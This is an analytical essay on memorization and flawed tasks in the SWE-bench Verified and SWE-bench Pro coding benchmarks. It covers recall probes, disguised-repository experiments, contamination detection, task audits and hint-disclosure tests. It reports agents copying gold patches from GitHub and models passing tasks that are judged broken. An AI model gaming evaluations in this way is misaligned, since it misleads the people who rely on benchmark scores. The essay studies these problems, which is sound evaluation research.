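GPT-5.2 received the task ID django-11451 and most of the issue's title, which asks that a login function make no database query when the username is `None`. It named the right file and method and wrote the new condition exactly as in the gold patch, `if username is None or password is None`, although the prompt had not mentioned the password.

GPT-5.2 labelled its diff approximate and put the lines in a different place from the real patch, though OpenAI calls it the exact gold patch. On some sites, users log in with an email address or another field instead of a username. The function then receives no username and looks for the other field among its remaining arguments. The real patch runs its check after this lookup, but GPT-5.2's version runs it before, which would lock out everyone on such a site.

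The prompt to Claude Opus 4.5 described the change in astropy-13236, a task from an astronomy library, and asked for the file, the function, a comment in the code and the lines beneath it. Opus 4.5 got all of these right, reproducing a two-line comment and four lines of code word for word. The gold patch deletes exactly these lines, so Opus 4.5 had recited the old code. Any solver can read that code in the repository, and the prompt had already revealed that the pull request changed it.

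Gemini 3 Flash gave the most impressive recitation. Given only the ID django-11099, it wrote a patch that stops usernames from ending in a line break. Both changed lines and their line numbers match the gold patch. A programmer could guess the change itself, because `\Z` is the usual way to make a Python search pattern stop at the very end of a text, but not which of Django's thousands of fixes belongs to number 11099. The model must have seen the number together with the fix, either in a copy of the benchmark or on GitHub, where 11099 is the pull request number. It remembered the issue less exactly, and got the wording slightly wrong when asked for the title character for character.

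These transcripts are good evidence that the models remember particular tasks. But none of the three gold patches introduces a new name or message, so none of the recitals includes the kind of arbitrary detail that narrow tests require. OpenAI's only published example of a model recalling such a detail is still GPT-5.2's recollection of `edit_only`.

### Three examples out of 1,500

Three models and 500 tasks make 1,500 combinations. OpenAI published one example per model, all chosen from the strong cases. It does not report how many cases were strong, or how many it discarded because GPT-5 had leaked the answer. Its statement that every model could reproduce a gold patch or details of a task statement "for certain tasks" could therefore refer to a few tasks per model or to hundreds.

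Without these counts, nobody can check whether models are more likely to pass tasks they can recite. OpenAI says it has evidence that they are, but the published probe does not provide any.

OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, with no complete patch recited word for word. This suggests that persistent questioning alone does not make a model produce the patch. However, the fixes in SWE-bench Pro are longer, which makes them harder to recite in full even for a model that has seen them just as often.

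Chen and colleagues do give rates, from a test in which people questioned the models. Experts split each task statement into pieces and ordered them from broad to specific. They gave the model the task ID and a few pieces, then added more each round. The model never saw the repository or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer against the hidden reference for correct details that the prompt had not yet included. They sorted the results into four grades: no recall, recall of files or symbols, recall of the idea behind the fix, and recall of the patch or tests.

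The 65% of tasks on which every model showed some recall include those where a model named only a file or a symbol. The 18% with the highest grade (at least 90 tasks) are more relevant to unstated details. But this grade also covers modified lines of code, and a good programmer who has read most of an issue can often write a one-line fix correctly without having seen it. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the recall test on issues too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often models do the same.

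### Turning QuerySet into LedgerSuite

Chen and colleagues then took the opposite approach. Instead of asking what a model remembers, they disguised the repository and measured how much worse the model did. They made four kinds of changes, none of which affects what the software does:

- A language model rewrites the task statement, and a second model and an engineer check that the meaning is the same.
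- A translation program gives the project's files, modules, classes and functions new names.
- Functions and classes within a file appear in a different order.
- The code around the fault does the same thing in a different way, with the fault still in it.

The renaming replaces each part of a name separately. If "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", then `QuerySet`, Django's class for a set of database results, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Ledger" replaces "Query" in every other name too. Python's own names and those of outside libraries stay the same. The real files keep their old names, so the program translates everything the agent reads into the new names and translates the agent's commands and edits back.

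The researchers ran the same simple agent on the original and disguised repositories, using three different disguises per task and averaging the results.

| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes | Total fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not run | 42.3% | 14.4 |

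Renaming the repository had the largest effect of any single change and accounts for all of DeepSeek's drop. Rewording the issue statement did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points, so the models evidently did not rely on recognizing the issue's exact text.

Gemini's 14.4-point fall is not comparable with the other models' results, because Chen and colleagues ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. We would expect its fall to be larger if memory were responsible. To confirm that, they would have had to run Gemini on the other 200 tasks too and find a smaller fall.

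### The control on newer issues

Chen and colleagues tested whether disguising a repository makes the work harder by running GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

With only 19 passes, the control can't rule out a moderate effect. On SWE-bench Verified, the model's pass rate fell by 11.2 points, a loss of 24% of its passes. Losing the same proportion of 19 passes would mean losing four or five, and chance could easily hide a change that small. A fall of 11.2 points would have left about seven passes, which the researchers would certainly have noticed, but the proportional comparison may be fairer because the model started with a much lower pass rate on these tasks.

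How much work the agent did is clearer evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the renaming made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions and read three and a half times as much text. On the newer tasks, it took 8% more actions and read 22% more text. If the new names were equally confusing on both sets of tasks, these increases should have been similar.

However, the newer tasks also come from different projects. Chen and colleagues observed that the extra work was greatest in long-established, widely used repositories. General familiarity with a project could explain this as well as memory of particular fixes could. Testing models on new Django issues in a disguised Django repository would help to separate the two explanations, since a model would know the project but could not have seen the fixes.

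One of their examples suggests that familiarity mostly reduces searching. In django-11999, Django overwrites a user-defined method whose name follows the pattern `get_FOO_display`. In the original repository, the agent searched for that pattern in the right folder and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, it submitted the same patch but took 217 actions, most of them spent looking around. Across all tasks, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository.

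The agent had a limit of 250 actions per task, so this successful run would have failed if the search had taken slightly longer. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 actions to 100, and it may have failed some tasks it had previously passed because it reached the limit. Those tasks would count as evidence of memorization even if the model had never remembered the fix and only needed more actions to find the fault.

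### Memory or meaning

A programmer can infer from the name `QuerySet` that the class holds the results of a query, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting software. Even someone who had never heard of Django would therefore work faster with the original name.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham et al., 2025) measured how much language models depend on this information by replacing the names in short programs and asking for summaries. GPT-4o recognized a Minesweeper game in the original code, but with the names replaced it could only describe the code line by line. Its average score for summarizing classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. Replacing names made little difference in programming-contest solutions, whose variables already have names like `a` and `n`.

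Le and colleagues also found that renaming made models recall memorized outputs less often. They gave programs new inputs and counted how often a model predicted the output for the old input, which it could only have remembered. Llama 4 Maverick did so nine times with the original contest programs, five times when the names were hard to tell apart and three times when they were misleading. Familiar names can prompt a model to recall an answer as well as help it understand the code, so a fall in score after renaming combines the two effects.

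Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found that misleading names often shift a model's answers towards what the names suggest. The effect was smaller when the model could work out the answer from nearby code without relying on the name. This could explain why renaming does more harm in a large repository, where the agent uses names to decide which of many files to open.

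Other changes that preserve behaviour also lower scores, even though they keep the names of functions and classes. Li and colleagues replaced direct imports with chains through four extra files, put a file of the same name in front of the faulty one, and moved constants into separate data files. The average resolve rate of eight models on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the number of files they opened nearly tripled. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning across files. Their changes make a repository more tangled, which renaming does not, so their result is compatible with the renaming result. But a lower score in an altered repository does not by itself measure how much a model had relied on memory.

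A more direct measure would be which names the agent writes. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) uses this measure in an experiment that renames up to 19 symbols in a library. It classifies each symbol as correct if the agent uses only the new name, stale if only the old one, mixed if both, and invented if neither. An agent that writes `QuerySet` in a repository that contains only `LedgerSuite` is relying on memory, whether or not its code runs.

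### Names that do not exist yet

For underspecified tasks, the important names are those that the hidden tests require but the repository does not yet contain. Chen and colleagues build their list of replacements from the code before the fix, so it omits names like `get_annotation`, which the Pylint tests import.

Suppose the disguise turns "get" into "fetch" and "visibility" into "exposure", so Pylint's existing function `get_visibility` appears as `fetch_exposure`. A solver with no memory of the fix might follow this pattern and call its new function `fetch_annotation`. When the program translates the patch back, it reverses only the replacements it recorded during the run. If it recorded the change from "get" to "fetch" separately, the name becomes `get_annotation` and the tests can import it. If it recorded only whole names, `fetch_annotation` stays in the patch and the import fails.

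A solver that remembers the original fix can simply write `get_annotation`. This name contains none of the replacement words, so the program has nothing to translate and the tests pass. On such a task, the renaming could make a solver that inferred the name from convention fail while one that memorized it still passes, which is the reverse of the experiment's assumption. Chen and colleagues had reviewers check 100 samples of each transformation to see whether the task and the available information were the same, but the reviewers did not check what happens to newly invented names.

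They don't report separate results for tasks with narrow tests. OpenAI counted only 49 of these, and models already failed many of them in the original repository, so the translation problem probably explains little of the overall fall. For the same reasons, the overall fall is very weak evidence of how solvers pass those 49 tasks.

### Checking whether the fix was there to learn

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, distrust both asking a model to recite the fix and comparing its patch with the original. A model can work out from the issue a patch much like the original, or it can remember the fix and write it differently. The second problem would also affect Anthropic's check on Claude Mythos Preview. Wu and colleagues instead ask whether the fix was in the code that a model trained on. Companies usually train on recent copies of public repositories, so a fix that was still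 in the project at the model's training cutoff was probably in the training data.

Their method begins by testing whether the model has seen the repository at all. It selects passages that recur in the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to predict from context. It shows the model the text before that word and counts a hit if the model supplies it. If a model that has never seen the repository gets each word with probability *P*₀, the probability of at least *k* hits in *n* trials is

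*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀ⁱ (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

For Python, a *P*₀ of about 8% worked best. At that rate, a model would get one or two words out of 20 by chance, and six or more only about 0.4% of the time. The actual method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

The rest of the method, which does not involve the model, looks for the lines of the gold patch in the project as it stood at the training cutoff, allowing for small rewrites. If the comparison is inconclusive, it runs the task's tests with the project's later code in place of the patch.

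Wu and colleagues checked the method on three open models whose training data is public. On SWE-bench Verified, it identified 98% of the fixes that were in the data and wrongly flagged about 9% of those that were not. Older methods, which rely on how confidently a model predicts a text, did little better than guessing.

Wu and colleagues then applied it to 159 leaderboard submissions, 123 of them for SWE-bench Verified. Every commercial model appeared to have seen all the repositories, so only the dates and later history of the fixes distinguished one task from another. They call a task contaminated if the model probably had the fix in its training data, whether or not the model remembers it.

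### Exposure and success

For the Claude 4 models, the method classified 326 of the 500 fixes as seen and 174 as unseen. All ten leading submissions scored lower on the unseen tasks than on the full benchmark, by 5.2% to 11.8% in relative terms. On tasks expected to take one to four hours, their scores were at least 20% lower. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models rely more on memorization when the problem is hard.

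Their counts also allow a direct comparison of seen and unseen tasks. The results below are for the submission with the largest overall fall, the open-source agent OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Expected time for the fix | Seen tasks | Solved | Unseen tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 137 | 88% | 57 | 75% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 170 | 67% | 91 | 65% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 17 | 47% | 25 | 24% |
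| Over 4 hours | 2 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| All | 326 | 75% | 174 | 62% |

Part of the overall gap comes from the mix of tasks, since long tasks make up 15% of the unseen group and 6% of the seen group. If the unseen group had the same mix as the whole benchmark, the agent would score about 65% on it. That would be about five points below its score of 70.4% on the full benchmark, instead of eight. The same correction reduces the drop for TRAE, the top-scoring agent, from four points to one.

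The result for long tasks rests on very few cases. OpenHands solved 14 of the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band (33%) and 6 of the 25 unseen ones (24%). Solving two more unseen tasks would have raised that rate to 32%. In the middle band, which contains over half the benchmark, the solve rates for seen and unseen tasks hardly differ.

The unseen tasks may also be harder in other ways. Most fixes in SWE-bench Verified date from before 2023, so when a fix counts as unseen for a recent model, it is usually because the project later removed or rewrote it. Code that developers soon rewrite may be unusually difficult, or the original fix may have been faulty. A test based on a faulty fix is hard to pass without knowing what the fault was.

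The gap has also shrunk over time, from 42.5% for the best GPT-4 submission to 5.2% for the 2025 submission with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed model and 10.3% for the one with GPT-5. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalize better. The trend fits poorly with OpenAI's claim that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, at least for models released up to August 2025. But weaker models would lose more on harder tasks even if they had memorized nothing, which could also explain the trend.

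Agents passed some tasks whose fixes were not in their models' training data and failed others whose fixes were. All ten leading submissions failed on 30 tasks of the second kind. In 16 of these, the agents changed the wrong part of the code, and in 8 they fixed only part of the problem. In django-14792, for example, the original fix changes one line in a function that returns the name of a time zone, but TRAE edited a different function in the database code. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents could not apply a memorized patch because they had not found the right place for it. It is equally possible that the models had not memorized the patch, since a model retains only part of its training data.

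But all ten also solved 61 tasks whose fixes they had not seen. About a third of the issues hinted at the solution, and most of the fixes changed a single file. None of the 25 unseen tasks that all ten failed contained such a hint.

Wu and colleagues did not sort these tasks by whether their tests require unstated details. Applying their method to the required names could separate two of the explanations for passes on such tasks. A model can learn `edit_only` from later versions of Django, which still use it, but it can't learn a name that way if the project dropped it soon after the fix. If models passed narrow tests about equally often whether or not the required name survived, knowledge of later versions could not be the main explanation.

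## SWE-bench Pro, which tells the solver more

If a task specifies the name `get_annotation`, a solver doesn't have to remember or guess it. The data company Scale AI took this approach in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Anyone can download the 731 tasks that come from 11 public projects.

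The average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files, and Deng and colleagues left out every fix that changes only a few lines. Fixes this long would make the tasks especially unfair if the solver had only the issue.

Deng and colleagues also tried to keep the tasks out of training data by choosing public projects with copyleft licences, which oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. They expected the licences to deter AI companies, but the licences do not prevent training, and the projects are still on GitHub.

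### Requirements and interfaces

A task statement in SWE-bench Pro has up to three parts. The first is a *problem statement*, which people wrote in the style of a GitHub issue from the original issue, commit messages and pull request. Sometimes these sources contained little information. One commit had only the title "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", and the writer expanded it into a full bug report with steps to reproduce the problem.

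The second part, the *requirements*, lists what the solution must do, based on the tests. If a test checks for an exact error message, a requirement gives that message. The third part, the *interface*, appears only when the fix adds or changes public functions or classes. It lists their names, arguments and files.

Deng and colleagues give an example from Open Library, an online book catalog. The site gets book data from Amazon, and according to the problem statement, it should try Google Books when Amazon has nothing. There are many ways to divide this work into functions. The interface lists `fetch_google_book`, `process_google_book` and several others, and places them in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`. The original author could have chosen differently, but the solver can read these choices in the task.

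The requirements are supposed to describe behaviour without prescribing an implementation, but the Open Library list names the existing method that must save the new records and the function that must replace the old Amazon code in another file. The list therefore gives the solver part of the design as well as the names.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, calls this "requirements inflation". Its author audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found that the requirements often describe details of the gold patch that no test checks. The audit also found tests that hardly check the requested feature, and a case where the tests require a bug. In Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the original developer made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The hidden tests come from that commit, so a correct implementation fails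 them.

To pass the Flipt task, a solver has to make the same mistake as the original developer. A solver could do this by accident, perhaps by copying the neighbouring operator's code and forgetting to change it, but a capable one rarely would. Passing this task is therefore much better evidence of memory or test access than correctly guessing a sensible function name.

### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

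OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks that might be broken. These then went through two separate reviews.

In the first review, agents investigated each task with access to its repository. They could run the tests and study how models had failed. After several independent investigations of a task, an OpenAI researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

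In the second, five software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch before seeing the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

OpenAI sorted the defects into four types:

- Overly strict tests require implementation details that the prompt does not give.
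- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour.

The first two correspond to the narrow and wide tests in OpenAI's February audit. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

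Unlike the 59.4% from February, these percentages cover the whole benchmark, because OpenAI screened every task. But nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the percentages leave out any defects it missed. Sound tasks that reviewers wrongly marked as defective would make the percentages too high. For tasks that the agents had flagged, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, so the two reviews often disagreed about what was wrong with a task even when they agreed that it was defective.

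In an example OpenAI published, a task asks for a method that writes a table-of-contents entry as text. The prompt says that exact spacing matters, and its example has one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the prompt exactly will fail.

In an ordinary underspecified task, the solver can look for a missing detail in the code, but here the added text gives a wrong answer. A solver could still pass without having seen the tests. The second space probably comes from an empty label between the entry's level and its title, and code that joins these fields in the obvious way, with a space on each side of the label, would produce it. A solver who writes that code and doesn't check it against the example may do better than one who checks.

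The company Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch was correct. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the patches that the language model considered correct.

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, it called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose.

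### More passes than sound tasks

With an audit of the whole benchmark, the ceiling argument can be applied to SWE-bench Pro as it was to SWE-bench Verified. The 80.3% belongs to Claude Mythos 5, according to *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a wiki page that summarizes Anthropic's system card. It corresponds to about 587 of the 731 tasks. The agent-assisted review left 531 tasks unflagged, so even if Mythos 5 solved all of those, it must also have passed

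587 − 531 = 56

tasks that the review considered broken. Some of these may have been tasks with low coverage, which are easy to pass. There were about 30 (4.1% of 731). If Mythos 5 passed every one, it still passed at least 26 of the 170 tasks with other defects.

Scores have risen since then. In November 2026, the AI company Morph listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9%, or about 657 tasks, in a collection of scores that developers report for their own models. The table gives the minimum number of broken tasks passed at each score.

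| Tasks counted as broken | Number | Ceiling | Fewest passed at 80.3% | Fewest passed at 89.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted review, all | 200 | 72.6% | 56 | 126 |
| Agent-assisted review, without low coverage | 170 | 76.7% | 26 | 96 |
| Engineers, all | 249 | 65.9% | 105 | 175 |
| Engineers, without low coverage | 180 | 75.4% | 36 | 106 |

Mythos 5's score is an average over five trials, so the 56 is also an average, and the broken tasks it passed may have differed between trials. The calculation for Opus 5.5 also assumes that its score covers the same 731 tasks in their original form.

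OpenAI called the flagged tasks broken, not impossible, so a solver may pass some of them by luck or by implementing the natural behaviour instead of following a misleading prompt. A score of 80.3% requires only about a 15% chance of passing each of the 170 tasks, or about 26 passes. A score of 89.9% requires an average chance of at least 56%, which is hard to reconcile with details that nobody could reasonably infer.

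The agent may also have found the solution online. The team behind a repaired version of the benchmark found that a frontier model had copied gold patches from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The 114 it lost is about twice the 56 that Mythos 5 needs, so Mythos 5's score can't be interpreted without knowing what its agent could access online.

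Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on how the models are run. Scale runs models itself with an identical scaffold, and the top score on its leaderboard in November was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. That is below every ceiling in the table, so it neither suggests memorization nor rules it out.

### Repairing the statements

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues reviewed the public tasks again and repaired or discarded 480 of them. Jeff Da was one of the two lead authors on the original benchmark.

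Two automated audits followed two earlier rounds of repairs. In one, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the gold patch. In the other, four agent setups attempted every task, and a judge model decided whether the agent or the task caused each failure. Together the audits flagged 200 tasks, and OpenAI's agent-assisted review separately reached the same number. A team of 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks, 43 of which stayed unchanged.

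The engineers' rule was that the instruction must state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch achieves it. They did not loosen tests to fit an instruction. When a test checked how the original author happened to write the code, they discarded the task, because stating that detail would have given away the solution.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
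|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| The grading script or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

About half of the 480 tasks are in the set because of changes to their grading scripts, and many of those changes only limit which tests the script runs. Unstated requirements affected 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark, even though people had written requirements for these tasks to prevent this.

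The repairs add a check that the 2024 review of SWE-bench lacked. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, wrote a solution from the revised instruction alone. Dan and colleagues kept the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. One success shows that someone can pass without having seen the gold patch, though it does not prove that every reasonable solution would pass.

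In one task, Vuls, a security scanner, has to list the applications on a Mac. When it cannot read an application's name, the test requires the folder name without its ending, such as `Sample` for `Sample.app`. The original instruction did not say this. Agents reported `Sample.app` or an error text, and no agent setup had solved the task. After the engineers added the rule to the instruction, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it.

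They examined 27 repaired instructions in this way. In 18 of these tasks, every agent setup had failed with the original instruction, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. At least one setup had passed each of the other nine without the text that the engineers later added. The sample is small and leans towards tasks that agents failed, so the one-third share passed without the added text is not a general rate. But the results suggest that missing details do stop strong agents, including on tasks whose fixes have been public for years, and that strong agents also pass some tasks without those details.

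The 119 repaired tasks with unstated requirements support the same conclusion. Only 25 came from flags that the engineers confirmed. A final review of the whole set found the other 94, most of which neither audit had flagged. Four strong agent setups had attempted all of these unflagged tasks, so either the agents passed or the judge attributed their failures to their own mistakes. The repairs mostly added short details, such as an exact value, an ordering or a function's arguments. Many of these details must have been easy to infer, or the agents already knew them.

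This matters for the ceiling. Among the flagged tasks, the engineers confirmed 60 in which the tests required something unstated or contradicted the instruction. If only those were impossible, the ceiling would be

(731 − 60) / 731 = 91.8%,

and even Opus 5.5's 89.9% would be below it. Adding the 96 tasks with such defects that turned up in the final review would lower the ceiling to 78.7%. The result depends on whether a small gap in the instruction makes a task impossible, and the experience with those 94 tasks suggests that it often doesn't.

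The repaired benchmark has 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them with network access limited to the model itself. Each task was solved by at least one frontier system, so a perfect score is possible and a high score is no longer suspicious in itself. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol stops a model from fetching a fix but not from remembering one. But remembering the required details gives a model less of an advantage now that the instructions supply them.

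A second group repaired the benchmark at about the same time and named its version SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Dan and colleagues, this group revised 102 tasks identified in public complaints and earlier audits, including OpenAI's. It also blocked code-hosting sites and hid test files from the agent. It checked the revisions by running models on them instead of asking an engineer to write a new solution. A model's pass is weaker evidence that a task has been repaired, since the model may have memorized a detail that the new instructions still omit.

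### Withholding the extra text

When Deng and colleagues introduced the benchmark, they tested how much solvers depend on the added text by removing it. With the full text, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With only the problem statement, their scores fell to 8.4% and 8.2%.

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. Such tests probably explain much of it, but the requirements also tell a solver what to build and sometimes how, so a solver without them has more to work out as well as more names to guess. The results also fit poorly with the paper's statement that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone.

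In *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026) varied the text more finely, making 17 kinds of change to SWE-bench Pro statements and testing a Qwen and a Gemma model on the results. Both models did worse without clues to the fault's location or a description of the expected behaviour. When information was missing, Qwen searched more widely, sometimes until it ran out of turns, whereas Gemma settled early on a plausible reading and wrote its patch. Solve rates could also fall when the researchers flattened lists or removed headings but kept all the content. Editing a statement can therefore change the score without changing the information in it.

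To isolate names, researchers have to determine which ones the tests need. Jatin Ganhotra wrote about this problem in *Hidden naming contracts in SWE-agent benchmarks* (April 2026). A hidden naming contract exists when the tests use a name from the reference solution that appears in neither the issue nor the repository. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* turns the idea into DefUse, a rule that a program can apply.

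DefUse compares the old code and tests with the new ones and collects the names that each change introduces. It then keeps a name in two cases:

(defined in the new code and used in the new tests) or (defined in the new tests and used in the new code).

In the bus timetable example, the original author defines the helper `service_over` in the new code and the tests import it, so DefUse would disclose it. DefUse would also disclose `last_departure`, even though a solver might have inferred that name from the existing functions. If the author had written another helper that only `service_over` calls, DefUse would leave it out, because no test result depends on whether it exists.

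The rule found at least one such name in 68 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, about a quarter. On a set of 131 tasks, it disclosed 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for an automated imitation of SWE-bench Pro's method.

### What happens when solvers get the names

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* tested three models on the 68 tasks with different amounts of information about each name. Of the versions without prose, the most detailed is a *declaration*, which gives the name, its kind (such as function or class), its file and, for a function, its arguments. One task adds a function to Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The function chooses language settings, and its declaration gives the name `get_best_parsable_locale`, a new file called `locale.py` and the arguments `module` and `preferences=None`.

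Every model used the same simple agent. The table shows how many of the 68 tasks each one solved.

| What the agent received besides the problem statement | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT 5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 (10.3%) | 2 (2.9%) | 38 (55.9%) |
| Names | 15 (22.1%) | 7 (10.3%) | 37 (54.4%) |
| Names and kinds | 14 (20.6%) | 8 (11.8%) | 37 (54.4%) |
| Declarations | 20 (29.4%) | 10 (14.7%) | 50 (73.5%) |
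| Declarations and one sentence on each name | 11 (16.2%) | 11 (16.2%) | 45 (66.2%) |
| Declarations and a full description | 19 (27.9%) | 16 (23.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

Declarations helped all three models, and they also raised DeepSeek's passes on a set of 29 Java tasks from 5 to 10. Some of the failures without declarations were therefore caused by the tests' unstated requirements rather than a lack of programming skill. But declarations also contain some design information. For example, the argument `preferences=None` suggests that the Ansible function should accept a list of preferred settings, which a solver might not have thought of.

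Each figure comes from a single run per task, so chance affects the results. On the larger set of 131 tasks, Luna ran twice with the problem statement alone and solved 77 tasks the first time and 85 the second. On the 68 tasks, chance would give the difference between two of Luna's runs a standard deviation of up to 5.5 tasks. Luna's gain of 12 from declarations is a little over twice that, and DeepSeek's gain of 13 is nearly three times its own standard deviation. The benefit is probably real for both models, but its size is uncertain.

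The bottom rows also look odd. Luna solved 50 tasks with declarations but only 39 when it also received a description, which should not have made the tasks harder. DeepSeek solved nine fewer tasks when it got one more sentence about each name. Layout may be partly responsible. In a separate run, DeepSeek received declarations and the same two kinds of description in a different layout, and it solved 49 of the same 68 tasks, compared with 19 here. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* warns against comparing the two results directly, but they still show that how a hint is written can matter more than whether it is included.

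### Luna's 38 passes without the names

Each of the 68 tasks has a name that DefUse classifies as impossible to recover from the issue alone. Luna solved 38 of the tasks without being given any of these names.

The agent received the problem statement and the repository, but neither the requirements nor the interface that SWE-bench Pro normally provides, so it also lacked the stated behaviours and exact messages. However, the benchmark's writers had added missing information to the problem statement where they thought it necessary, and this may have included some of the required names. DefUse would not have detected them there, since it looks only at the code and the tests.

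A judge model rated how easily an engineer could have recovered each of the 160 names in these tasks, using the four degrees of recoverability, from 0 (stated in the issue) to 3 (freely chosen). The average was 1.88. Even if all the other names were stated in the issue, at most 63% (1.88 / 3) could have been free choices. By the judge's ratings, a solver therefore had some way to obtain at least 37% of the names.

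Those ratings may be too low. The judge had access to the function's arguments, its file and a description of what it does, which make a name look more obvious than it would to a solver. The judge was also GPT 5.6 Luna itself, which may rate a name as natural because it memorized that name in training.

The two weaker models gained from being given the names alone, but Luna did not. Either Luna could already supply the names in most of the tasks it could solve, or the names were no use to it without the arguments and files. The second explanation fits Luna's gain from declarations, and the judge rated arguments as harder to recover than names (2.45 on the same scale). But that explanation covers only the tasks Luna failed. In the 38 it passed, Luna had to get the names, files and arguments right without help, unless the graded tests did not depend on them.

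GPT-5 kept about a third of its passes when Deng and colleagues withheld the requirements and interface. Luna kept about three quarters on these 68 tasks, solving 50 with declarations and 38 with the problem statement alone. The two experiments used different tasks, agents and hints, and GPT-5 was limited to 50 turns while Luna was limited to 250. Newer models may also have become better at reading a project's conventions. SWE-bench Pro's requirements and interfaces state the names that its hidden tests require, and they have been public since September 2025, after GPT-5 appeared and well before Luna did, so Luna could have learned some of those names in training.

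The experiment did not test whether Luna could recall the names, so its 38 passes could have come from inference, memory or both. Repeating the experiment on tasks newer than the model would help distinguish between these explanations.

### How much a task should reveal

Disclosing implementation details makes a task fairer, but it can also give away part of the solution. For the Ansible task, the full hint is 13 times as long as the declaration. It adds the system command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. In the separate run with the other format, DeepSeek solved 20 of the 68 tasks with declarations and 49 with the descriptions added. Some of the 29 extra passes may be due to clearer requirements, and others to the solver being given a plan to carry out.

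*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* tries to separate these effects by having the judge compare each piece of information with the gold patch. The judge rated the full descriptions at 1.81 out of 3 for how much of the solution they reveal, and names, files and arguments at 0. But the zero follows from the scale, which defines a thing's name, its location and how it is used as revealing nothing. The judge rated each text three times, and its ratings of the descriptions all matched only about 41% of the time, compared with 94% for function arguments.

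The LessWrong post found that requirements frequently give away more than the tests need, but Dan and colleagues' engineers repaired or discarded only 22 tasks for leaking the solution. They rejected 26 of the flags that claimed a leak, more than for any other kind of flag. One repaired task, from the email program Tutanota, originally specified which block of code to change inside which function. The new version describes the error that users of the code should see and leaves the solver to find the location.

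Revealing more names helped the strongest model, Luna, only a little. Of the 131 tasks, it solved 91 with the declarations that DefUse selects and 95 with those from the imitation of SWE-bench Pro's method, which revealed 14 times as many names. The weaker models gained more. DeepSeek went from 17 solved tasks to 29, and MiniMax from 20 to 29. A benchmark for frontier models could therefore leave out most of the names it now reveals and still produce similar scores.

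DefUse would give a solver names such as `get_annotation`, but not unstated values such as the wording of the deprecation warning in scikit-learn-14520 or the string `"0-0-0"` in the Django date task.

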